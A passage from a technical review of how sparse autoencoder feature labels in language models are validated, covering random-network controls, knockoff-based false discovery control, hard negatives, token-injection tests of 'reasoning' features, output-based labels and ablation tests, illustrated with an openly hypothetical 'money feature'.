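The trained and random networks did differ in the kind of feature they produced. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took each feature's top examples and computed the share $p_v$ of its total activity that fell on each token $v$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature with all its activity on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and a feature with its activity spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower, and features didn't become more complex in later layers.

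Entropy alone doesn't measure how abstract a feature is. It was also high in the noise-input version, where the features didn't track anything in the text, so a high value is informative only alongside a good score. A low value can also be misleading, because a feature that responds to "the" only in mathematical writing has an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary.

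### The earlier result on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control in 2023 and reached a different conclusion. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which kept the same weights but destroyed their arrangement. Many features of the shuffled model responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them sensibly. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. According to Heap and colleagues, automated scores in that study also distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one.

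Heap and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to network size. In their smallest models, too, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and the gap between randomised and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. They speculate that larger SAEs have more specific features, which are easier for a scorer to recognise.

Other differences could have contributed. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on activity inside the layer, while the residual stream also carries each token's embedding forward to later layers. Their score was a correlation over the whole range of activation strengths, which is a harder test of a label than judging whether marks are in the right place. The Pythia experiments don't separate these factors from size.

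The two studies agree fairly well about the features themselves. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argued that single-token features explain the matching scores, because "active on this word" is the easiest label to write and to apply. The commenter noted that all three random-network features sampled in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The thread contains no new experiment, and no formal rebuttal of Heap and colleagues seems to have appeared, but their own entropy results support the commenter's explanation. A feature for the word "coffee" counts as much toward an average fuzzing score as one for amounts of money in any currency.

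### How random weights preserve structure in text

A toy model by Heap and colleagues shows how a network that has learned nothing can still have features with accurate labels. Let $z$ be a long list of concepts, few of them present at once, and let a matrix $D$ compress this list into a shorter vector $x$, with a little noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

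Multiplying $x$ by $W$ changes the directions of the concepts $z$ but not the concepts themselves, so an SAE may be able to recover them from $Wx$ as well as from $x$. In a random transformer, for example, the word "coffee" always starts from the same embedding, and a fixed matrix always turns it into the same new vector, which an SAE can represent with a feature. The label "the word *coffee*" then describes the text correctly but is not evidence of learned computation.

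The label "amounts of money" would be much better evidence of training. In a fully randomised network, "pounds", "dollars" and "rupees" have unrelated embeddings, so a single feature covering all three would need some other source for the connection. If the network keeps its trained embeddings, they may already provide part of that connection.

Real networks also apply nonlinear steps, which might destroy this structure. Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse signals into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with one nonlinear step. The three signals remained visible in the output and were, if anything, more distinct.

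In a larger test, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on sparse artificial data and on Gaussian noise, before and after passing each through a random network. Before the network, the SAEs needed much less activity to represent the sparse data than to represent the noise equally accurately. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that random networks make almost any input look fairly sparse. Word embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network. They therefore leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure in their input or add some of their own. Added sparsity probably isn't enough to produce a good label, though, because a label can only score well if the feature varies with something in the text.

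In chess, by contrast, Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their explanation is that a concept in language often corresponds to a rare word, so the input is already sparse in a way that matches meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the same way.

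Some controls on language models do separate trained from random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. Average scores for the trained and random versions were 0.80 and 0.61 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral. None of 175 candidates reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen or Gemma model, but 11 did in the random Mistral. The paper attributes the random models' scores above 0.5 to similarities between input embeddings that survive random weights, which fits the toy model. Because the random Mistral averaged 0.68, a score of 0.68 in the trained Mistral would not be evidence of a learned feature, even though it is above the 0.5 baseline. The paper used only one random seed.

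*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* proposes a second check, which is to retrain the SAE from different starting points and see whether the same features reappear. The paper's SAEs also got high detection scores on a random GPT-2, but their features didn't reappear. This is hard to reconcile with the single-token explanation, because a retrained SAE ought to find the direction of a common word again. The random GPT-2 may have produced a different mixture of features from the random Pythia models. A feature that always reappears can still have the wrong label, because reappearance is evidence only about the feature.

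### Random parts in the sparse autoencoder

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained ordinary SAEs and three kinds of baseline:

- In the frozen-decoder baseline, each feature's direction $d_i$ is random and never changes, while the encoder learns when to use it.
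- In the soft-frozen baseline, the direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, an angle of about 37 degrees.
- In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder's directions are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder, so chance largely determines which texts activate each feature.

The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. For each SAE, the researchers sampled 200 features and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each one from up to 15 top examples. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the label to classify 50 activating and 50 random non-activating texts. The headline average accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The soft-frozen version of one design, BatchTopK, averaged 0.88, but the frozen-encoder version did far worse,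 with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

This difference affects how to interpret the headline result, because a detection score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the two baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder could learn freely from the activations of a real language model. Their high scores show that a good label doesn't require a fully learned direction, but not that randomly chosen activity gets good labels. The frozen-encoder result suggests that it usually doesn't. If nearly all the fully trained features scored above 0.7, the bound $b/a$ would mean that features with random activity make up at most about a third of those that pass.

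The soft-frozen directions also have more room to learn than the name implies. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. But if $r$ is the random starting direction and $t$ is any target at right angles to it, the direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

meets the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted angle of any random start. That rules out a full match but leaves room for a substantial partial one.

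They also tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a target. A score for editing facts through the SAE fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, but this comparison didn't include label scores.

Each frozen-encoder feature that scored well responds to an arbitrary direction in a trained model's activations, and some of those directions pick out texts with a common theme. The high-scoring labels from the baselines included "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Such labels may describe the texts correctly even if the language model has no separate unit for the theme. They are also broad, and testing a label against random non-activating texts seldom reveals that it is too broad.

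On the other measures, "match" is too strong a word. With three training runs per condition, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of 60 comparisons of concept detection and fact editing. Many of the differences were small, though, and the label scores came from a single run. Small differences can also reflect imprecise measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took several measures. He found that two of its metrics shouldn't be used at all, and that the others were noisier and worse at distinguishing SAEs than researchers had assumed.

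Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether four SAE designs could recover known features from synthetic data. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They gave each SAE exactly the right number of features and the right average number of active features, and counted a direction as recovered if an SAE feature closely matched it.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
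|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all directions were equally common, the three weaker designs explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. The widely quoted figure of 7–9% comes from the more realistic case, where some directions were thousands of times more common than others. In that case, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions except the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features other than those that produced them. A label might then describe the SAE's feature accurately without describing any unit that the language model uses.

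TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so the data contained enough information for the task, and the other designs must have failed there for another reason. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial directions also occurred independently, unlike concepts in text. No formal rebuttal of this paper seems to have appeared either, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

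### Chance correlations among thousands of features

Finding which features are related to a particular topic requires a different null. Take an SAE with 32,768 features, of which 500 are truly related to whether a film review is positive. Suppose all 500 pass a significance test at the 5% level. About 1,613 of the remaining 32,268 will also pass by chance, so 76% of the apparent discoveries will be false.

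The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 1.5 in a million, which prevents nearly all false discoveries but may also exclude many of the 500. A less severe approach is to control the false discovery rate. If $R$ is the number of selected features and $V$ the number selected falsely, the aim is to keep

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right] \le q$$

for a chosen error rate $q$. In the November 2025 study, Enkhbayar did this with Model-X knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that varies together with the other features in the same way, but adds no information about the topic. The procedure has five steps:

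1. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences, each marked as positive or negative, through Pythia-70M and recorded the activity of an SAE's features at one layer. Of its 32,768 features, he kept the 512 with the highest average activity.
2. A program estimated how these features vary together and generated a knockoff for each. Ideally, swapping any features with their knockoffs would leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 columns unchanged. The program didn't use the sentiment labels at this stage.
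3. A classifier learned to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unneeded coefficients to zero.
4. Each feature received the statistic $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is its own coefficient and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its knockoff's. If a feature has nothing to add, positive and negative values are equally likely.
5. For each possible threshold $t$, the program counted the features with $W_j$ at or above $t$, written $N_+(t)$, and those at or below $-t$, written $N_-(t)$. It then selected every feature at or above $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

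$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t)$$

The last step works because useless features should have values below $-t$ as often as above $t$. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 of the 512 features, or 25%. At most 11 features had a value of −0.158 or lower, since the right-hand side of the condition was 12.9. The guarantee limits the average share of false selections to 10% over many repetitions, but any one selection could contain more. It is therefore weaker than Enkhbayar's claim that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false.

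The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero. He used a single random seed, so the study doesn't show how much the selection would change with new knockoffs.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations goes too far. The money feature would probably fail this test because prices have little to do with whether a film review is positive, but it would still be a real feature. The test can also miss weak relationships, and it treats a feature as useless if others already supply the same information. Rare features never entered the test because Enkhbayar selected candidates by average activity. Eight of the top ten features were active on more than a quarter of the inputs.

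### Label errors that a null control misses

The method cannot directly reject a spurious label, because the correlation behind such a label is real. In the made-up table for the money feature, a scorer using the label "British politics" accepts 22 of 100 activating texts but only 2 of 100 random ones. If researchers marked texts for British politics and ran the knockoff procedure, it could correctly select the money feature. It might reject the feature if a true politics feature were also among the candidates, because the money feature would then add little.

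Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't expose labels that are wrong but score well. Ronge and colleagues found a feature for the token "coff" labelled as "references to coffee", and a random network can have such a feature too. An explainer would probably make the same mistake in both networks, and the label would score well in both because coffins are rarely mentioned. The comparison also misses labels that are too broad or that leave out a feature's effect on the output. Even when the average scores differ clearly, the comparison doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

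A null test of the label "British politics" would have to use text that is about British politics but not about money. A tester could take excerpts that don't activate the money feature from the same newspapers and run the random-text test on them. If the explainer again produces "British politics", the label probably reflects where the excerpts came from rather than what activates the feature.

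## Tests that change the input or the model

Excerpts that come from the same newspapers as the money feature's top examples but don't activate it can also replace random web text as hard negatives in the detection test. The tester can then check whether a scorer using the label "British politics" accepts them.

### Counterexamples that resemble the examples

Ma and colleagues developed this idea in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They choose hard negatives by their similarity to a feature's activating examples, and tests with these negatives revealed biases in existing labelling methods. A common way to find such negatives is to embed every sentence in the corpus, rank the sentences by cosine similarity to the activating examples, and keep the most similar ones on which the feature is at zero.

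The made-up counts below show how much a score can change. They extend the earlier table for the money feature and use only the feature's strongest activating examples. The similar negatives are reports from the same newspapers about ministers, with no mention of money. Each count is how many of 100 excerpts the scorer accepts.

| Label | Activating | Random negatives | Similar negatives | Score, random | Score, similar |
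|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts of money (correct) | 100 | 2 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Numbers (too broad) | 100 | 44 | 70 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Sums in pounds sterling (too narrow) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| British politics (spurious) | 96 | 2 | 90 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

"British politics" drops almost to chance because the activating and non-activating excerpts now share a topic. "Numbers" falls too, since political reports contain many dates and vote counts. "Sums in pounds sterling" keeps its perfect score because hard negatives test precision, and that label's fault is low recall. Random negatives are an even easier test when there are few of them, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses only ten per feature.

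Hard negatives can also come from the SAE. EleutherAI suggested using texts that activate features with similar decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a protocol that scores each label twice, against up to 50 random excerpts and against up to 50 on which a similar feature is active but the labelled one isn't. Two language models write labels and test each other's, so a label scores lower if only the model that wrote it can interpret it.

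A test is more demanding when its negatives are texts from similar features. If an SAE has split prices arbitrarily between two money features, the texts for one are hard negatives for the other. A scorer given the label "amounts of money" will accept nearly all of them, and the score will fall to about 0.5 because of a fault in the SAE rather than the explainer.

Negatives also need the same format as the activating excerpts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small. Each activating example was a 17-token window with the strongest activation in the middle, while a program placed the marks in the non-activating examples. A rule that ignored the label and checked only whether the middle token was marked scored higher than the language models that took the test. Three of the four public pipelines in the study contained such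 a cue. A tester could introduce another by cutting hard negatives differently from activating excerpts.

*Revising and Falsifying* also changes the form of the label. The explainer writes a set of components instead of one phrase, and a tree-based search refines them. If a feature is active on both money and Korean verbs, the label can list the two separately. A single phrase broad enough to cover both would also fit a lot of text that doesn't activate the feature. The researchers found that the new format and the search both improved label quality.

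### How researchers select features for reasoning

Close counterexamples matter even more when researchers choose a feature because it separates two collections of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines contrastive selection, a common way to find reasoning features. In this method, a researcher runs a model over texts that contain reasoning, such as worked mathematics solutions, and over ordinary web text, then picks the features whose activity differs most between the two.

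Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

They kept the top 100 features for each configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset). In the main configurations, these features had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the texts fairly well.

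However, worked solutions differ from web pages in many ways besides the reasoning. They repeat words such as "wait", "but" and "let", often in set phrases. A feature that responds only to "wait" would rank highly, and "reasoning" would be a spurious label for it, much like "British politics" for the money feature.

### Why sparsity may favour a simple cue

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such features. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

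$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The vector $v_1$ is a cue that is the same every time, such as the direction for "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, including its phrasing and how it divides a problem into steps. It is random, spreads evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The dictionary already contains exactly the right directions, all at right angles to each other, so only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ can remove information.

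The penalty shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue has one large coefficient, which shrinks from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. The varying part is divided among $k-1$ directions, with a typical coefficient of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ on each. If $k$ is large, nearly all of these fall below the threshold and disappear. The theorem limits the average energy (squared length) that survives:

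$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert^2 \le b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $z_{2:k}$ are the coefficients on the varying directions.

When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps 80% of its strength whatever the value of $k$. If the varying part covers four directions, about half of its energy survives. If it covers 100, the theorem's upper bound is 5.4%, and an exact calculation gives about 1%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features. With 32 features and 10,000 directions, at most 7% of the varying energy survives.

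In the model, pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If all reasoning also shared a direction independent of wording, that direction would be as easy to keep as the cue, and an SAE could have a true reasoning feature. The theorem also applies to a fixed dictionary, not to the training that produces one. Ma and colleagues describe its value as motivational and rely on experiments to test real features.

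### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. In some versions they put three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. In others they inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or single tokens together with the words that usually come before them. They then calculated Cohen's $d$ between the altered and original texts and classified each feature by its largest effect in any version.

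| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Average share of candidates, 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Across all 22 configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates were at least weakly token-driven.

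A feature can be called "token-driven" without responding to every altered text. If it is inactive on all the original texts and active, at a constant strength, on a quarter of the altered ones, $d$ is already 0.82. The versions that include preceding words may also insert a little real reasoning. Still, a large effect from scattered tokens is good evidence that a feature can be active without any reasoning in the text.

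The same result can support one label and count against another. Inserting "£40m" into a recipe should activate the money feature. This activation would support the label "amounts of money", but it would be hard to explain if the correct label were "British politics".

### Searching for exceptions

Token injection had little effect on the context-dependent features, so Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test up to 20 of them in each of the 14 main configurations. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and some texts that strongly activated it, with the activation at each token, and proposed what the feature was detecting.

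Gemini then tried to produce false positives by writing text that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and false negatives by paraphrasing the reasoning texts that activated the feature most. A false positive counted only if its activation was more than half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts, and a false negative only if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three of each.

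Gemini classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, and did so with high confidence for 236 of them. Many of the features responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", including in texts with no reasoning.

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is reliably more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on other text that shares phrases with reasoning, and remains stable when a paraphrase preserves the reasoning.

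The label "reasoning" may still be useful even if the feature fails this definition. Three false positives and three false negatives prove that the label has exceptions, but they don't measure its precision or recall. If a feature tracked reasoning but failed to activate on 30% of good paraphrases, a set of twenty paraphrases would include at least three false negatives 96% of the time. Many features have imperfect sensitivity, so a persistent search might reject labels that are accurate enough for most purposes. Running the same search on features with uncontroversial labels, such as the one that responds to coffee in several languages, would show how often it rejects good labels. The results also depend on which texts Gemini classifies as reasoning.

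The definition also requires that a feature's activation not depend on wording, which would be wrong for many labels. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for particular words need not stay active when those words are replaced. If a feature is labelled "phrases that introduce an explanation" and doesn't activate on a paraphrase without such a phrase, that supports the label.

The injection results are better evidence of how common the problem is, because they compare every candidate with an untouched baseline. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrastive selection. They don't rule out features that mix cues with reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features.

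### Agents that test their own labels

An agent can also write better labels with the tools Gemini used to find exceptions. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has an agent propose several explanations of a feature, design experiments to test them, and revise them based on the activations it observes.

Jhaveri and colleagues found that models mostly test examples that fit their current guess. Starting with several explanations should help with this. An agent considering only "British politics" may write one political speech after another, but if it is also considering "amounts of money", it has a reason to try a grocery bill, for which the two labels make different predictions.

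Han and colleagues report that SAGE's labels were more accurate than those from existing methods, both for predicting when a feature is active and for generating text that activates it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did no better than Delphi, so the ability to run experiments doesn't guarantee a better label. The two agents used different models and scores, and the choice of score may explain part of the disagreement. A score based on generating text from a label penalises labels that are too broad but, like any confirming test, not those that are too narrow.

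*SAEExplainer* includes a comparable test with people. Each rater saw a label and two texts on similar subjects, one that strongly activated the feature and one that didn't activate it at all, and had to choose the activating one. A label that names only the shared subject doesn't help raters choose, but a narrow label that fits the strongest activations can still do well.

### Labels written from the output

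Changing the text can show when a feature is active, but not what it contributes to the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues use two methods to label features based on that contribution.

The first, VocabProj, treats the feature's direction $d_i$ as if it went straight to the end of the model. It applies the model's last normalisation step and then $W_U$, the matrix that turns final activations into a score for every possible next token:

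$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

An explainer writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication, but they don't reflect what later layers do with the feature. EleutherAI similarly included a list of promoted tokens in an explainer's prompt.

The second method, TokenChange, measures the effect directly. The researchers run 32 short random prompts through the model, run them again with the feature held at a high value, and average the change in each token's score. They then give the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

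Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels against the model's output by turning up the labelled feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. A language model then chose which of the three sets of text matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma-2, the language model chose correctly 49% of the time with ordinary labels from activating examples, 57% with VocabProj labels and 55% with TokenChange labels.

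The ordinary labels generally did better on a separate test of when the feature is active. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall, improving on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests for Gemma-2. One feature was active on sentences about financial and business competition, and its main effect was to promote the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. The output labels also helped the researchers find text that activated some features previously thought to be dead.

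The tests are too lenient to establish that a label is correct, though. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences to fit the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. Suppose a feature that responds to sums of money is wrongly labelled "British politics". If one in ten sentences about British politics mentions a sum of money, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five does, which could be enough for the label to pass. Adding a false phrase to a label is also unlikely to lower its score much on either test, so a combined label could score well even if half of it were wrong.

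Choosing among several candidate labels by simulation score also improved results on the input test. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the selected labels passed 90% of the time, compared with 86% for ordinary labels. Only the selected labels beat the combined labels on that test.

### What happens when a feature is removed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often features with a strong statistical link to a concept also affect the model's predictions of it. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers in each of two small Pythia models. Each concept is a single next token. If "million" is the next token 0.1% of the time in general but 2% of the time when a feature is active, its enrichment for that feature is 20. Sixteen null features, including random directions, had enrichments below the study's threshold of 4.

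The researchers selected the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and tested them on new text. They removed a feature's contribution from the activation,

$$h' = h - f_i\,d_i$$

and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the increase in prediction loss where the concept comes next, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the increase elsewhere. The test statistic is

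$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Suppose that removing the money feature raises the loss by 0.30 before "million" and by 0.01 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.10. Then $S = 2.9$ and the feature passes.

Removing any active feature might disturb the model's predictions, so the researchers looked for three control features for each selected feature, from the same layer and with similar activity but a different concept. They tested the controls on the selected feature's concept, so a control for the money feature would also have to affect "million" to pass. Of the 600 selected features, 195 had too few test cases or no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval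 for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points, and the share of selected features supported ranged from 24% to 58% across SAEs.

Enrichment is therefore informative about a feature's effect, but more than half of these strongly enriched features failed the test. A feature that failed could still have a correct label. For example, "amounts of money" could accurately describe when a feature is active even if the feature has no effect on "million".

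The test can also miss effects that exist. To check this, the researchers used the model's gradients to choose directions that should affect the concept, then removed them. In the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the SAE features. Correcting for the missed 10% would raise the 40% only to about 44%, but ordinary features probably have weaker effects than the chosen directions, so the test may miss more than 10% of them. In the larger model, removing the chosen directions often had the wrong relative effect, so failures there are hard to interpret.

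The result also depends on the intervention. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Ablation may miss a useful feature because another one has the same effect. If two money features are active on the same prices, removing either one could have little effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this point about redundant pathways in general. They also describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model didn't normally use. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the feature normally has that role.

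Matched controls are useful for steering too. Ma and colleagues amplified three of their candidate reasoning features, and accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The features might be interfering with reasoning, or such a strong change might be damaging the model in general. Amplifying features with similar activity but no link to reasoning would help distinguish these explanations.

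A researcher who tests thousands of features by ablation also needs to control false discoveries. Khera (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, does this with an evidence score that is updated after each ablation. The score starts at 1. If the feature has no effect, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the researcher checks. The researcher can therefore stop testing a feature as soon as there is enough evidence. A correction across features controls the false discovery rate even if their results are correlated. The method tests whether a feature is necessary, so redundant features can fail.

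### Why activity doesn't determine the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why a feature's activity alone can be a poor guide to the effect of intervening on it. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this. Removing the one ranked 23rd, which had been making "Turkish" less likely, raised the probability to 40.3%, even though it changed the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after their main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

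A small example shows why the problem arises. Suppose that an activation has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_2$ equals 1 on every natural text. Two models could compute the outputs

$$F = x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad G = x_1 + 5(x_2 - 1)$$

$F$ and $G$ give identical results on all the texts, so no statistic calculated from the texts can distinguish them. But lowering $x_2$ to 0 leaves $F$ unchanged and reduces $G$ by 5. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves activations in a direction in which natural text never varies, the observed data don't even determine whether the output will rise or fall.

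Researchers who have access to the model can calculate its gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in any direction. For an intervention that changes the activation $H$ by $\Delta(H)$, the estimated average effect on the output $F$ is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Guo and colleagues tested this on four combinations of model and SAE. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which learns how the output varies with a feature's activity, was right in only 17% to 35%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because the probe read only the last token and predicted no change for features that weren't active there. The gradient is less reliable for large changes, since the model's sensitivity can vary as the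 change grows.

If the feature ranked 23rd were labelled "the Turkish language", the label might describe its activity well. But a developer who removed the feature to make the model mention Turkish less would make it mention Turkish more.

### A protocol for the money feature

A tester could combine these methods to choose between the candidate labels for the money feature. Before writing any texts, the tester would set a threshold for counting the feature as active, such as 10% of its maximum activation, and a limit on how many exceptions a good label may have.

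Suppose the limit is one exception in ten. A label at that limit has about a 1% chance of producing six or more exceptions in 20 texts, so six or more would be reasonable grounds for rejecting a label. If a label is wrong on half of the texts, this rule rejects it 98% of the time.

The tester would then write 20 texts for each test below, all similar in length and format. Someone who doesn't know the candidate labels should check that the texts fit their descriptions.

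| Candidate label | New texts | Result that refutes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer fees for footballers | Rents, fines and grocery bills | At least 6 activate the feature |
| British politics | Ministers' speeches that mention no money | At least 6 don't activate it |
| Sums in pounds sterling | Prices in dollars, euros and rupees | At least 6 activate it |
| Numbers | Dates, football scores and telephone numbers | At least 6 don't activate it |
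| The letter "m" directly after a digit | Sums such as "forty million pounds" | At least 6 activate it |
| Amounts of money | Sums in many currencies and styles | At least 6 don't activate it |
| Amounts of money | The same sentences with "40 buses" or "40 miles" in place of the sum | At least 6 activate it |

If the feature works as described, the results will refute every label except "amounts of money".

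The exceptions are worth reading even when a label passes the test. If the feature ignores both sums in yen but responds to the other 18 sums, the label should probably say so. The tester would need new texts to check the revised label, because the old ones suggested the revision. The next step would be a detection test on natural text, since sentences written for a test may be unusually clear. It would use activating excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, with similar excerpts as negatives.

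Testing a separate label, "makes *million* and *billion* more likely", requires interventions. The tester would remove the feature from texts about large sums and add it to texts where it is normally inactive, then compare the changes in the probabilities of those words with the changes produced by control features of similar activity. The label fails if neither intervention affects "million" or "billion" more than the controls do, provided that a direction known to affect those words passes the same test. If a second money feature is active in the same places, the tester should also remove both together before rejecting the label.

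## How reliable the scoring models are

Writing and checking texts by hand, as in the protocol for the money feature, isn't practical for millions of features, so researchers leave that work to a scorer. The scorer can't simply approve a plausible label such as "British politics", because it would lose points for every grocery bill that activated the feature.

But a scorer can have the same weaknesses as the explainer. Parkhamchuk and Payne attributed the incorrect label "short substrings" to models' difficulty with letters. A scorer with that difficulty would struggle to apply the correct label, "tokens ending in *u*", so the correct label might score no better than the incorrect one.

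### Whether the scorer needs the label

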